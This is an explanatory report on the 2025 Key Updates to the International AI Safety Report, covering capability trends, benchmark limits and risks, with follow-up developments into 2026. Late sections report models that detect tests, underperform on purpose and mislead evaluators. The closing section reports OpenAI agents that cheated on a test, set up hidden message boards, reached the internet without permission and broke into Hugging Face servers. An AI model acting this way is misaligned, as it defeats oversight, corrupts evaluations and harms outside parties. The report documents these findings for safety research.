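# The 2025 Key Updates to the International AI Safety Report

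## What the Key Updates are and what the January 2025 report expected

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on what general-purpose AI can do, which risks it brings and how people can manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project, and governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025. Two shorter reports, the Key Updates, followed that year. The first, published on 15 October, covered capabilities and risks, and the second, published on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. All three reports describe evidence and leave the choice of policy to governments.

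General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots and coding agents. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) distinguishes it from narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, and from artificial general intelligence, a possible future AI that would match or surpass people on almost all cognitive tasks. General-purpose AI also includes AlphaFold-3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because a system can qualify by handling enough distinct tasks within a single field.

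### Origins and authorship

The series began in November 2023, when countries at the first international AI Safety Summit, hosted by the United Kingdom at Bletchley Park, agreed to support a joint scientific report. The UK government started the work and agreed to give the scientists complete independence. In its rules of procedure, the UK government (2024) asked the writers to seek consensus and allowed them to record dissenting views where differences remained. An interim report was presented at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Scientists, companies, civil society groups and policymakers commented on it, and 96 experts then contributed to the full edition, which was completed in January 2025, before a summit in Paris the following month. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated the members of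 its Expert Advisory Panel.

Much smaller teams wrote the Key Updates. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led both, with 16 other writers in October and 11 in November. The October update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*) states that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that it endorses no particular policy or regulatory approach. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

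The January report and the October update carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported the work. For the November update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, softened this to "does not necessarily represent". The Chair has ultimate responsibility for all three documents. A Key Update is therefore a review by independent researchers that governments help to organise, not a position agreed by 30 states.

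An asterisk in the reference lists marks a source that an AI company published, or a preprint (a paper released before peer review) with at least half of its authors at for-profit AI companies. Much of the evidence on the newest models comes from the companies that sell them, and readers can use the asterisk to see how much a claim depends on that evidence. In the January report, asterisks mark both of the main papers supporting the claim that language models improve predictably with more computing power.

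The United States probably still had a nominee on the panel when the updates appeared. Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce was a member in January 2025, and on 4 July 2025 the UK government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* named another Commerce official, Abby Warren. Both Key Updates give the panel's size as 30 countries but list no names. The next full edition, from February 2026, lists 29 countries, with only the United States missing from the original 30. Bengio confirmed at the time that the US had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version.

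### How developers build and measure these systems

Both the January forecasts and the later revisions depend on which stage of a model's development yields the improvement. Pre-training is the first and largest stage. Developers feed a model vast amounts of text, images and other data, from which it learns general patterns. In early 2025 this took weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training is any later training that strengthens particular abilities or behaviours. Developers often use reinforcement learning for this. They reward the model for good outputs, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, and it learns to favour the approaches that earned the reward.

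Inference is the process of running a trained model to respond to a request. Inference scaling means using more computing power on each problem, usually by having the model write a long "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before it answers. The January report had one prominent example to draw on, OpenAI's o1 from September 2024. It scored 83% on qualifying exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but each answer was slower and more expensive.

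An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human oversight. Developers can make one by adding a small amount of software to a general-purpose model. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. In 2021 the best models scored about 5% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. Three years later o1 scored 94.8%. How much such a jump means for real work was already disputed in January 2025, partly because some models had seen the test answers during training.

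### Three trajectories

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report concluded that AI capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly over the following months and years. It gave no probabilities for these paths and held that expert opinion and the available evidence supported each of them. Most experts agreed that AI could already solve textbook science problems up to graduate level and handle small to medium-sized programming tasks, but could not yet do useful housework as a robot, consistently avoid false statements or carry out a multi-day project alone.

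The faster paths were based on growth rates for the most advanced models. Researchers measure the computing resources, or "compute", used in a training run by counting the calculations it performs.

| Input to training | Estimated growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute for pre-training | 4x |
| Size of the pre-training dataset | 2.5x |
| Energy to power the chips during training | 3x |
| Algorithmic efficiency (less compute for the same result) | 3x, with higher uncertainty |
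| Hardware efficiency | 1.3x |

The January 2025 report projected that if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, developers would train some models with roughly 100 times the compute of 2023's largest by the end of 2026, and roughly 10,000 times by 2030. The 2026 figure fits that rate, which compounds to 64 times in three years and 128 times in three and a half. The report estimated that better algorithms would add a gain of about 27 times by the end of 2026, which would give a late-2026 model the equivalent of roughly 2,700 times the 2023 compute. Most of the growth in raw compute came from companies spending far more on chips, since the computing power a dollar bought rose only about 35% a year.

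The January 2025 report judged that growth at this pace was likely feasible until about 2030 and would more likely than not become infeasible after that. It expected data, chip production, capital and local energy supply to be the bottlenecks. Much of its case rested on a single 2024 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues, whose overall estimates spanned many orders of magnitude. According to that analysis, chip factories could by 2030 support a training run 100,000 times the size of the one behind GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. That was ten times what the trend required. The largest run in 2030 would need between 1 and 5 gigawatts of electricity, and one provider had already bought a 960-megawatt data centre.

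Data looked like a tighter constraint, because demand was growing fast enough to exhaust the human-written text on the internet by 2030. Developers could turn to images, audio and video, or to synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Synthetic data had worked well in mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is right, but its value was unclear in fields like medical research, where checking an answer may take months of experiments. The speed at which chips can pass information to one another also limited how large a training run could be. Some estimates put the largest possible run at between 10,000 and 10 million times GPT-4's compute, and the low end of that range matches the projection for 2030.

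### Why experts disagreed about scaling

Even a reliable forecast of compute would not have been enough to predict how capable the models would become. Researchers link the two using "scaling laws", mathematical relationships fitted to past training runs. In 2022, for example, Hoffmann and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that errors in predicting the next word fell smoothly as compute rose. Such laws had held across million-fold to billion-fold increases in compute, but they summarise observations and are not guaranteed to hold beyond the range researchers have tested. They also describe average performance, so they are a poor guide to when a particular skill will appear. For instance, language models prompted to work step by step could add large numbers accurately only once they reached a certain scale.

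Experts who trusted scaling pointed out that larger models had overcome many limitations of early language models such as GPT-1, which could rarely produce a coherent paragraph. They thought that more scaling, perhaps with refinements of existing methods, could bring AI to a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks.

The sceptics replied that the models partly memorise patterns, lack common sense, and do not understand cause and effect or the physical world. Some experiments supported them. When researchers inserted irrelevant sentences into primary-school word problems, the accuracy of a preview version of o1 fell by 17.5%. A model trained on the statement that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany could not always answer the question of who the ninth Chancellor was. On this view, further progress might need conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and can take years to put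 into practice.

Those experiments show that the models reasoned unreliably, not that they did not reason at all. The January report similarly said that a model can both memorise and reason, and that some systems had reached medal level at recent mathematics and computing olympiads on problems absent from their training data. Experts disagreed about whether such failures would shrink with scale, as earlier ones had, or were inherent in the method, and no experiment available in 2024 could settle the question.

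On the extremely rapid path, AI might also speed up its own development. In a 2024 study, AI agents beat human experts at open-ended AI research engineering when both had two hours or less, but lost when both had eight hours or more. Developers already used AI to write code, select training data and help design chips, but there was little research on how this affected the overall pace of AI development.

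### The Chair's note on o3

The January 2025 report covers evidence published before 5 December 2024. Between that date and publication, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which Bengio discussed in a Chair's note at the front of the report. o3 did markedly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and outperformed many human experts on some, but not all, of these tests. On one test of abstract reasoning, it made a breakthrough that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach.

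Bengio took the results as evidence that the pace of advance "may remain high or even accelerate", because inference scaling might overcome limits that bigger training runs had not. Inference scaling generally makes a model more expensive to use, but researchers were bringing the cost down, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown with its R1 model. Bengio also warned that developers' own use of AI might affect how fast they built the next models, and asked readers to bear in mind that the report's risk assessments were older than the capabilities they would encounter.

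All this rested on a company's early results for an unreleased model, and Bengio acknowledged that there was no public information about o3's performance on open-ended, real-world work. The body of the report already treated inference scaling as an additional route to progress that might prove more effective than larger training runs, and Bengio gave it more weight in his note after o3. The Key Updates later reported a change in the source of progress that the January edition had described as possible.

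### The evidence dilemma and the need for updates

Bengio presented o3 as a case of a wider problem for governments, which the January report called the "evidence dilemma". AI can gain abilities in leaps, while evidence about the resulting risks builds up slowly. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, society may be left unprepared or it may be too late to prevent the harm. The report gave the example of students using AI to cheat at school and university, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

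The writers saw a partial solution in arrangements that tie action to evidence in advance. Some trigger specific protections when tests reveal a new danger, and others require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Both kinds work only if someone keeps the evidence current, and a yearly report does that badly. The January edition was out of date on an important point before it appeared, and the next edition was not due until fourteen months after the December cut-off. In the foreword to the October update, Bengio wrote that significant changes can occur within months, "sometimes weeks". *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, gives the same reason for publishing short updates between full editions.

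### What followed the updates

The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. It narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. It kept three possible paths for AI progress, now to 2030, and gave each a mechanism or a condition. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because data or energy runs short; it could continue at its current rate; or it could accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. A year of further evidence had not ruled out any of the three. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) page, revised on 1 June 2026, still lists only two Key Updates, and no later one had been found by early December 2026.

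The scope was narrower partly because the UN General Assembly had created a body with a broader task, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. According to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, the panel has 40 members with terms from February 2026 to February 2029, and will report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Bengio co-chairs it. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) appeared in July and fed into the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the meeting brought together all 193 UN member states.

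## How the First Key Update revised the account of AI capabilities

The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, attributed recent progress in AI mainly to larger pre-training runs and refinements of existing algorithms. The First Key Update, published that October, attributed many of the past year's largest gains to work done after pre-training. Developers had used reinforcement learning to teach models to work through problems step by step, and had given those models more computing power for each answer.

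The First Key Update makes this claim more strongly in some places than in others. In the introduction, the new techniques "primarily" drove the advances, but later they did so only "in significant part", and pre-training "still remains important". The four largest training runs up to then had all produced models published in 2025. The weaker wording fits the evidence better. In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet beat it on several benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted, but OpenAI discontinued it anyway. Larger training runs still improved models, but developers had found a way to improve them with less computing power.

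### How a reasoning model is trained and run

A reasoning model begins as a base model produced by pre-training. Developers then give it problems with answers that software can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a programming task with a set of tests. The model writes a chain of thought and a final answer. If the answer passes the check, the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make similar steps more likely. Models were trained this way on millions of reasoning chains that they had generated themselves, so developers did not need a large new collection of worked solutions.

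This technique is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the answers that people prefer, and developers used it mainly to make models follow instructions and converse naturally. The newer form rewards correct answers, so it has the same limits as synthetic data and is hard to apply to strategic planning or creative writing.

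The finished model also writes a chain of thought when someone uses it, and may compare several approaches before it answers. The 2026 edition illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification for every line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, found that two fitted poorly, and correctly answered "coffee bean".

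Two studies cited in Bengio's January report found that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used at inference, so each doubling of computing power produces about the same improvement.

### Scores before and after

The figures in the table come from the October update, except for two, on GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, which come from the article Bengio and colleagues published the same day.

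| Test | Before | By summer or autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (over 2,500 expert-written questions in more than 100 subjects) | Under 5% (models from early 2024) | About 26% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software engineering problems) | About 40% (late 2024) | Over 60% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Inconsistent performance | Gold-medal level, five of six problems |
| 50% time horizon | 18 minutes | Over 2 hours, about a year later |
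| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | About 75% (December 2024) | 85% |
| FrontierMath (very hard, unpublished mathematics problems) | About 10% (early 2025) | About 25% |

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed the time horizon measure. Its researchers assembled 170 software and research tasks, from bug fixes that take minutes to features that take days, and measured each task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

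The First Key Update gives no doubling time for this measure, but an increase from 18 to 120 minutes in twelve months is about 2.7 doublings, or one every 4.4 months. The true figure is slightly lower because the final horizon was "over" two hours. The article published the same day gives the same result, with the horizon growing from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. Both estimates use only the end points rather than a fitted trend, and METR's longer series, which goes back to 2019, doubled about every seven months. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for real work. At 80% reliability, the best systems of 2025 could manage only tasks of 20 to 30 minutes.

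The First Key Update put the best models at just over 60% on SWE-bench, although OpenAI had announced a score of 71.7% for o3 ten months earlier, in December 2024, and Bengio had included o3 in the chart for his January note. Different testing conditions probably explain the gap. According to the caption of the January chart, o3 benefited from extra computing power and from better scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it plan and use tools. The October chart uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations. The starting points also differ, with the top system at 45% in August 2024 in the January report and at 41% at the start of the October chart. The rise of about 20 percentage points is a fair comparison within the October series, but developers could already reach the higher level, at greater expense, before the January report came out.

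The First Key Update did not restate the January report's three trajectories (slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress) or say how likely each had become. In their article, Bengio and colleagues went further and wrote that capabilities were "more likely to continue improving than to plateau". They reasoned that if developers could gain this much largely without bigger training runs, other clever techniques probably remained to be found. This conclusion is a judgement, since the success of one technique is only modest evidence that others exist.

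### Evidence that the scores overstated ability

Much of the October chapter warns that these numbers may overstate what models can do. One problem is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test material during training. A study of SWE-bench Verified found that models reproduced up to 35% of the text of its problems word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark designed to limit contamination, the best reasoning model without external tools solved 53% of medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones.

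The update cites an analysis by FutureHouse, an AI research organisation, which estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam were likely to be incorrect. A model that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong, so the errors matter more as scores approach the top. They are a poor explanation for a rise in scores from 5% to 26%.

The First Key Update also reported that rephrasing benchmark questions could cut reasoning models' performance by as much as 65%, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The figure comes from a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, which tested models by inserting irrelevant information into the questions. The 65% drop was for Phi-3-mini, a small conventional model. The January report had already cited the same study for a 17.5% drop in a preview version of o1, the only reasoning model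 in its account.

Simulated workplaces tested usefulness more directly. In customer service scenarios that experts judged realistic in 90% of cases, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks. In a simulated software firm, they completed 30% of 175 tasks, which included gathering information and writing emails. On open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. The First Key Update attributed these low success rates partly to AI systems' inability to learn an organisation's ways of working as a colleague does.

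Experiments on whether AI makes programmers more productive had mixed results. In trials at major companies, developers with AI code completion finished 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most. METR then ran a controlled study of 16 experienced developers working on large codebases they knew well. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it was speeding them up. These results are compatible because the studies involved different tools and different people. Someone who knows a codebase thoroughly may need longer to explain a change to an AI system than to make it. Sixteen developers are also too few to establish the effect on programmers in general.

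### Whether the models reason

The First Key Update used "reasoning" to describe what models visibly do, without implying human-like thought, and reported an unresolved dispute about what produces this behaviour. The sceptical case relied heavily on a finding by Apple researchers that reasoning models failed on problems above a certain complexity even with adequate computing power. This suggested that the models were using sophisticated pattern-matching, which breaks down when a problem differs too much from familiar examples. Other studies found that models settled on wrong answers early, reached right answers through flawed logic, and did much worse than people at simple spatial tasks such as recognising an object from another angle.

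None of this shows that the models cannot reason, because people also fail on puzzles that are long enough, and a system can be good at algebra and poor at spatial judgement. In October 2025 the First Key Update left open the practical question of whether the method works on problems unlike those in the training data, though it pointed to systems that pair a language model with a program that checks every step of a proof.

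Such proofs are now the best evidence against the claim that the models only match patterns. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) presents a proof by OpenAI's models of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. No one had solved the problem, so the models could not have memorised the solution, and the formal check rules out a correct conclusion reached through faulty steps. The result provides little evidence about spatial reasoning or fields where answers cannot be reliably checked.

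### How the October findings stand in late 2026

AI capabilities have changed most in mathematics. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised hardest tier of FrontierMath, up from a best score of about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

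AI agents have improved quickly at paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. The First Key Update was right about the gap between benchmark and workplace performance. That gap has since narrowed a great deal, but the best agent still falls short on more than half of the projects.

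Time horizons also kept growing. By January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the measure's developers. METR also revised its trend. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, horizons for models released since 2024 had doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. A commenter in *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had suggested that the faster growth might be a one-time effect of developers rapidly raising spending on reinforcement learning, and that the older, slower trend would resume once this spending matched spending on pre-training.

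METR's latest results do not show such a slowdown. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where no program could check success. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

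The First Key Update, published in October 2025, judged that AI "clearly" complements human researchers and does not replace them. This was reasonable at the time, because an autonomous research system had produced papers with shallow literature reviews, many failed experiments and occasional invented results. The judgement no longer holds generally in mathematics, because models now find complete proofs that specialists had sought for decades. It still describes work such as choosing a research direction, where feedback is slow and success is hard to define.

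Evidence on how much AI helps programmers remains mixed, for reasons similar to those in the October update. METR's *Notes* (2026) reported in March that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written solutions that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa examined Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa estimated, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. An eightfold rise in code could therefore accompany a much smaller rise in useful output.

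### Whether the shift away from pre-training lasted

Data that companies released in late 2026 support the First Key Update's October 2025 account. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same pre-training loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen and is not affected by later reinforcement learning. But GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

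Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* also found faster progress from around the time reasoning models arrived. One of its four measures, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no external tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on those conditions. Epoch AI cautioned that the effects of longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and greater inference computing are hard to separate because all three arrived within a few months of one another.

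Progress in pre-training then sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the figures as confirmation that pre-training could still produce better models.

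A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offered a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this view, the First Key Update in October described a period when one leading company's pre-training had stalled, and the steep fall in 2026 is partly catching up. The argument relies on public remarks and outside estimates of training times, but it fits the timing of the break.

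OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), concluded more broadly in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pre-training. GPT-4o and o3 show how much this can matter. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), also published a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that loss does not measure the reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

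According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted in December that two capability indices do not yet show a break in trend matching the jump in pre-training. They hypothesized that models differ in how well they turn longer outputs into better results. So pre-training is again a major source of progress, and reinforcement learning still strongly affects what a model can do with it.

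### Progress to 2030

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues returned to the possible trajectories of AI progress, which the First Key Update did not discuss. They judged that events since January 2025 had been largely consistent with rapid progress, and set out four scenarios for the period to 2030, developed with the OECD. Experts disagreed about which was most likely.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
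|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that keep relevant memories but learn new skills poorly | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can complete many month-long digital tasks | Five decades of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on chips |
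| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Some of that edition's expectations soon proved too low. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had given even odds that AI would reach 55% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Models passed both marks in 2026. The February edition also reported that most experts agreed AI could not do mathematics requiring novel insight. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture came eight months later.

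The fourth scenario depends partly on AI speeding up AI research. Forecasters with AI expertise had given a 20% chance that six years of progress would be compressed into two, and skilled generalist forecasters had given 8%. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offered the most direct evidence so far. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

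Outsiders cannot fully check that explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A pseudonymous LessWrong commenter proposed another explanation in a thread called *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up might therefore be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. If so, it would be a one-off gain from the training method that the First Key Update had described, and weaker evidence that AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

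## What the First Key Update said about risks

The second half of the First Key Update covers only risks with substantial new evidence since late 2024: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, effects on jobs, and AI companions. The strength of the evidence varied a good deal. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI for hacking, but almost everything known about biological weapons and oversight came from tests.

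### Biological weapons

The January 2025 report had found that new language models could write instructions for making pathogens and toxins that surpassed plans by experts with PhDs. It was uncertain whether a novice could use such instructions.

By October, three companies had released models with stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, a set of measures that make a model harder to steal and restrict help with such weapons. Its tests had neither established nor ruled out that Opus 4 was capable enough to require these measures. OpenAI applied its "High capability" safeguards to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 because it could not exclude the possibility that either model could help a novice create a biological weapon, though it had no definitive evidence of this. Google DeepMind added protections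 to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because it judged the model's technical knowledge sufficient to count as an early warning sign.

Anthropic and OpenAI would have made the same decisions whether their models were dangerous or their tests were too weak to tell. Their releases are therefore better evidence of how hard it had become to show that a model was safe than of what the models could do. DeepMind's finding is better evidence of what its model could do, although technical knowledge alone does not show that anyone could use it to build a weapon. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues summarised the 2025 releases as cases in which testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices, a description that fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than DeepMind.

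The First Key Update described a study in which language models troubleshot virology laboratory protocols better than 94% of the experts tested, drawing on knowledge that virologists consider rare. A novice without a supervisor would need this kind of help when an experiment fails. But the study compared only the quality of advice and did not test whether someone who followed it would succeed in the lab. The First Key Update also noted that AI helped more with some stages of weapons development than with others, and that many studies lacked peer review or independent replication. Researchers still disagreed about whether current systems would substantially help a realistic attacker.

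In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial of practical work with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. Those models date from about the same time as the precautionary releases, so the trial suggests that novices gained less from them than the test scores implied. Novices may still have gained a modest benefit that a trial of this size could miss, and developers have released much stronger models since.

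The trial also did not measure how much AI helps specialists. The First Key Update had already described AI systems that design custom proteins and automate parts of the research process, and automated laboratories that cut some experiments from months to hours. In August 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, cited in its newsletter a New York Times report that AI had designed whole genomes for 16 novel viruses, a first.

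Anthropic now uses separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold, for known weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

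### Cyberattacks and defence

In January 2025, general-purpose AI could handle cybersecurity tasks of low to medium complexity. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* already listed the ability to identify software vulnerabilities among AI's advances.

The October update added results from a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Organisers planted flaws in 54 million lines of code, and AI found 77% of them and patched 61%. The organisers could calculate these percentages because they knew how many flaws they had planted, but no one knows how many flaws ordinary software contains. Outside the challenge, defenders also have to install each patch without breaking the systems that depend on the code.

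The UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would "almost certainly" (its term for a probability of at least 95%) make cyberattacks more effective and efficient by 2027. Defenders sometimes already had only days to fix a flaw after its disclosure. AI companies reported that state-linked and criminal groups were using their models to analyse known vulnerabilities and write code for hacking tools. Europol, the EU's police agency, described a growing supply of malicious language models on the open and dark web. These reports show that attackers use AI, but not how much additional damage they do with it.

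It was unclear in October 2025 whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. An attacker may need only one critical flaw, whereas a defender has to find and patch them all. But an attack usually takes several steps, and each gives the defender a chance to notice it. That advantage shrinks if AI can carry out all the steps quickly, because defenders then have less time to respond. At the time, AI systems were still poor at completing whole attacks without human guidance, and the First Key Update considered human attackers working with AI the main near-term threat.

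Within months, models were completing whole attacks in simulations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests them on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an attacker can get through only by completing a long series of steps. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of two ranges in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had become faster.

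These abilities also spread quickly. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A company can monitor how customers use a model on its own servers, but not how people use copies they run themselves.

In August 2026 Michael Dalton, one of the presenters of OpenAI's findings at the Black Hat security conference, warned that fully automated attacks "are real, now". According to the Center for AI Safety, Dalton added that no one had given an equivalent demonstration of fully automated defence. Defenders have some advantages, including early access to new models. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an alliance with rival AI laboratories for cybersecurity testing, at the same time as Mythos Preview. On the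 evidence so far, automation has advanced faster for attack than for defence since October 2025, though the effect on losses is much less clear.

### Awareness of being tested

In January 2025, experts broadly agreed that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but disagreed about whether future systems would acquire them. The First Key Update raised the more immediate problem that some models could, under certain conditions, tell they were being tested and change their behaviour. Such models can pass tests without being safe to use. A few studies had recorded models misleading evaluators about their abilities or training objectives, including by underperforming.

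The First Key Update stressed that this evidence came mainly from laboratories, and cited research finding that the models' abilities were not yet sophisticated enough to cause harm in deployment. Four months later, Bengio and colleagues reported that models more commonly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

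### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May, when an agent left a note in a shared software system asking other agents for a missing file. Others found ways to use the same system as a message board and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had not enabled either for many of these tasks. OpenAI rebuilt the system in early July after an outage, and the rebuild erased the messages. One OpenAI team had noticed them in late May, but the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the messages were. Agents soon built another board. Thousands of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

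The agents were trying to pass a difficult test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% came from those 198. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they continued because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, then went ahead. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

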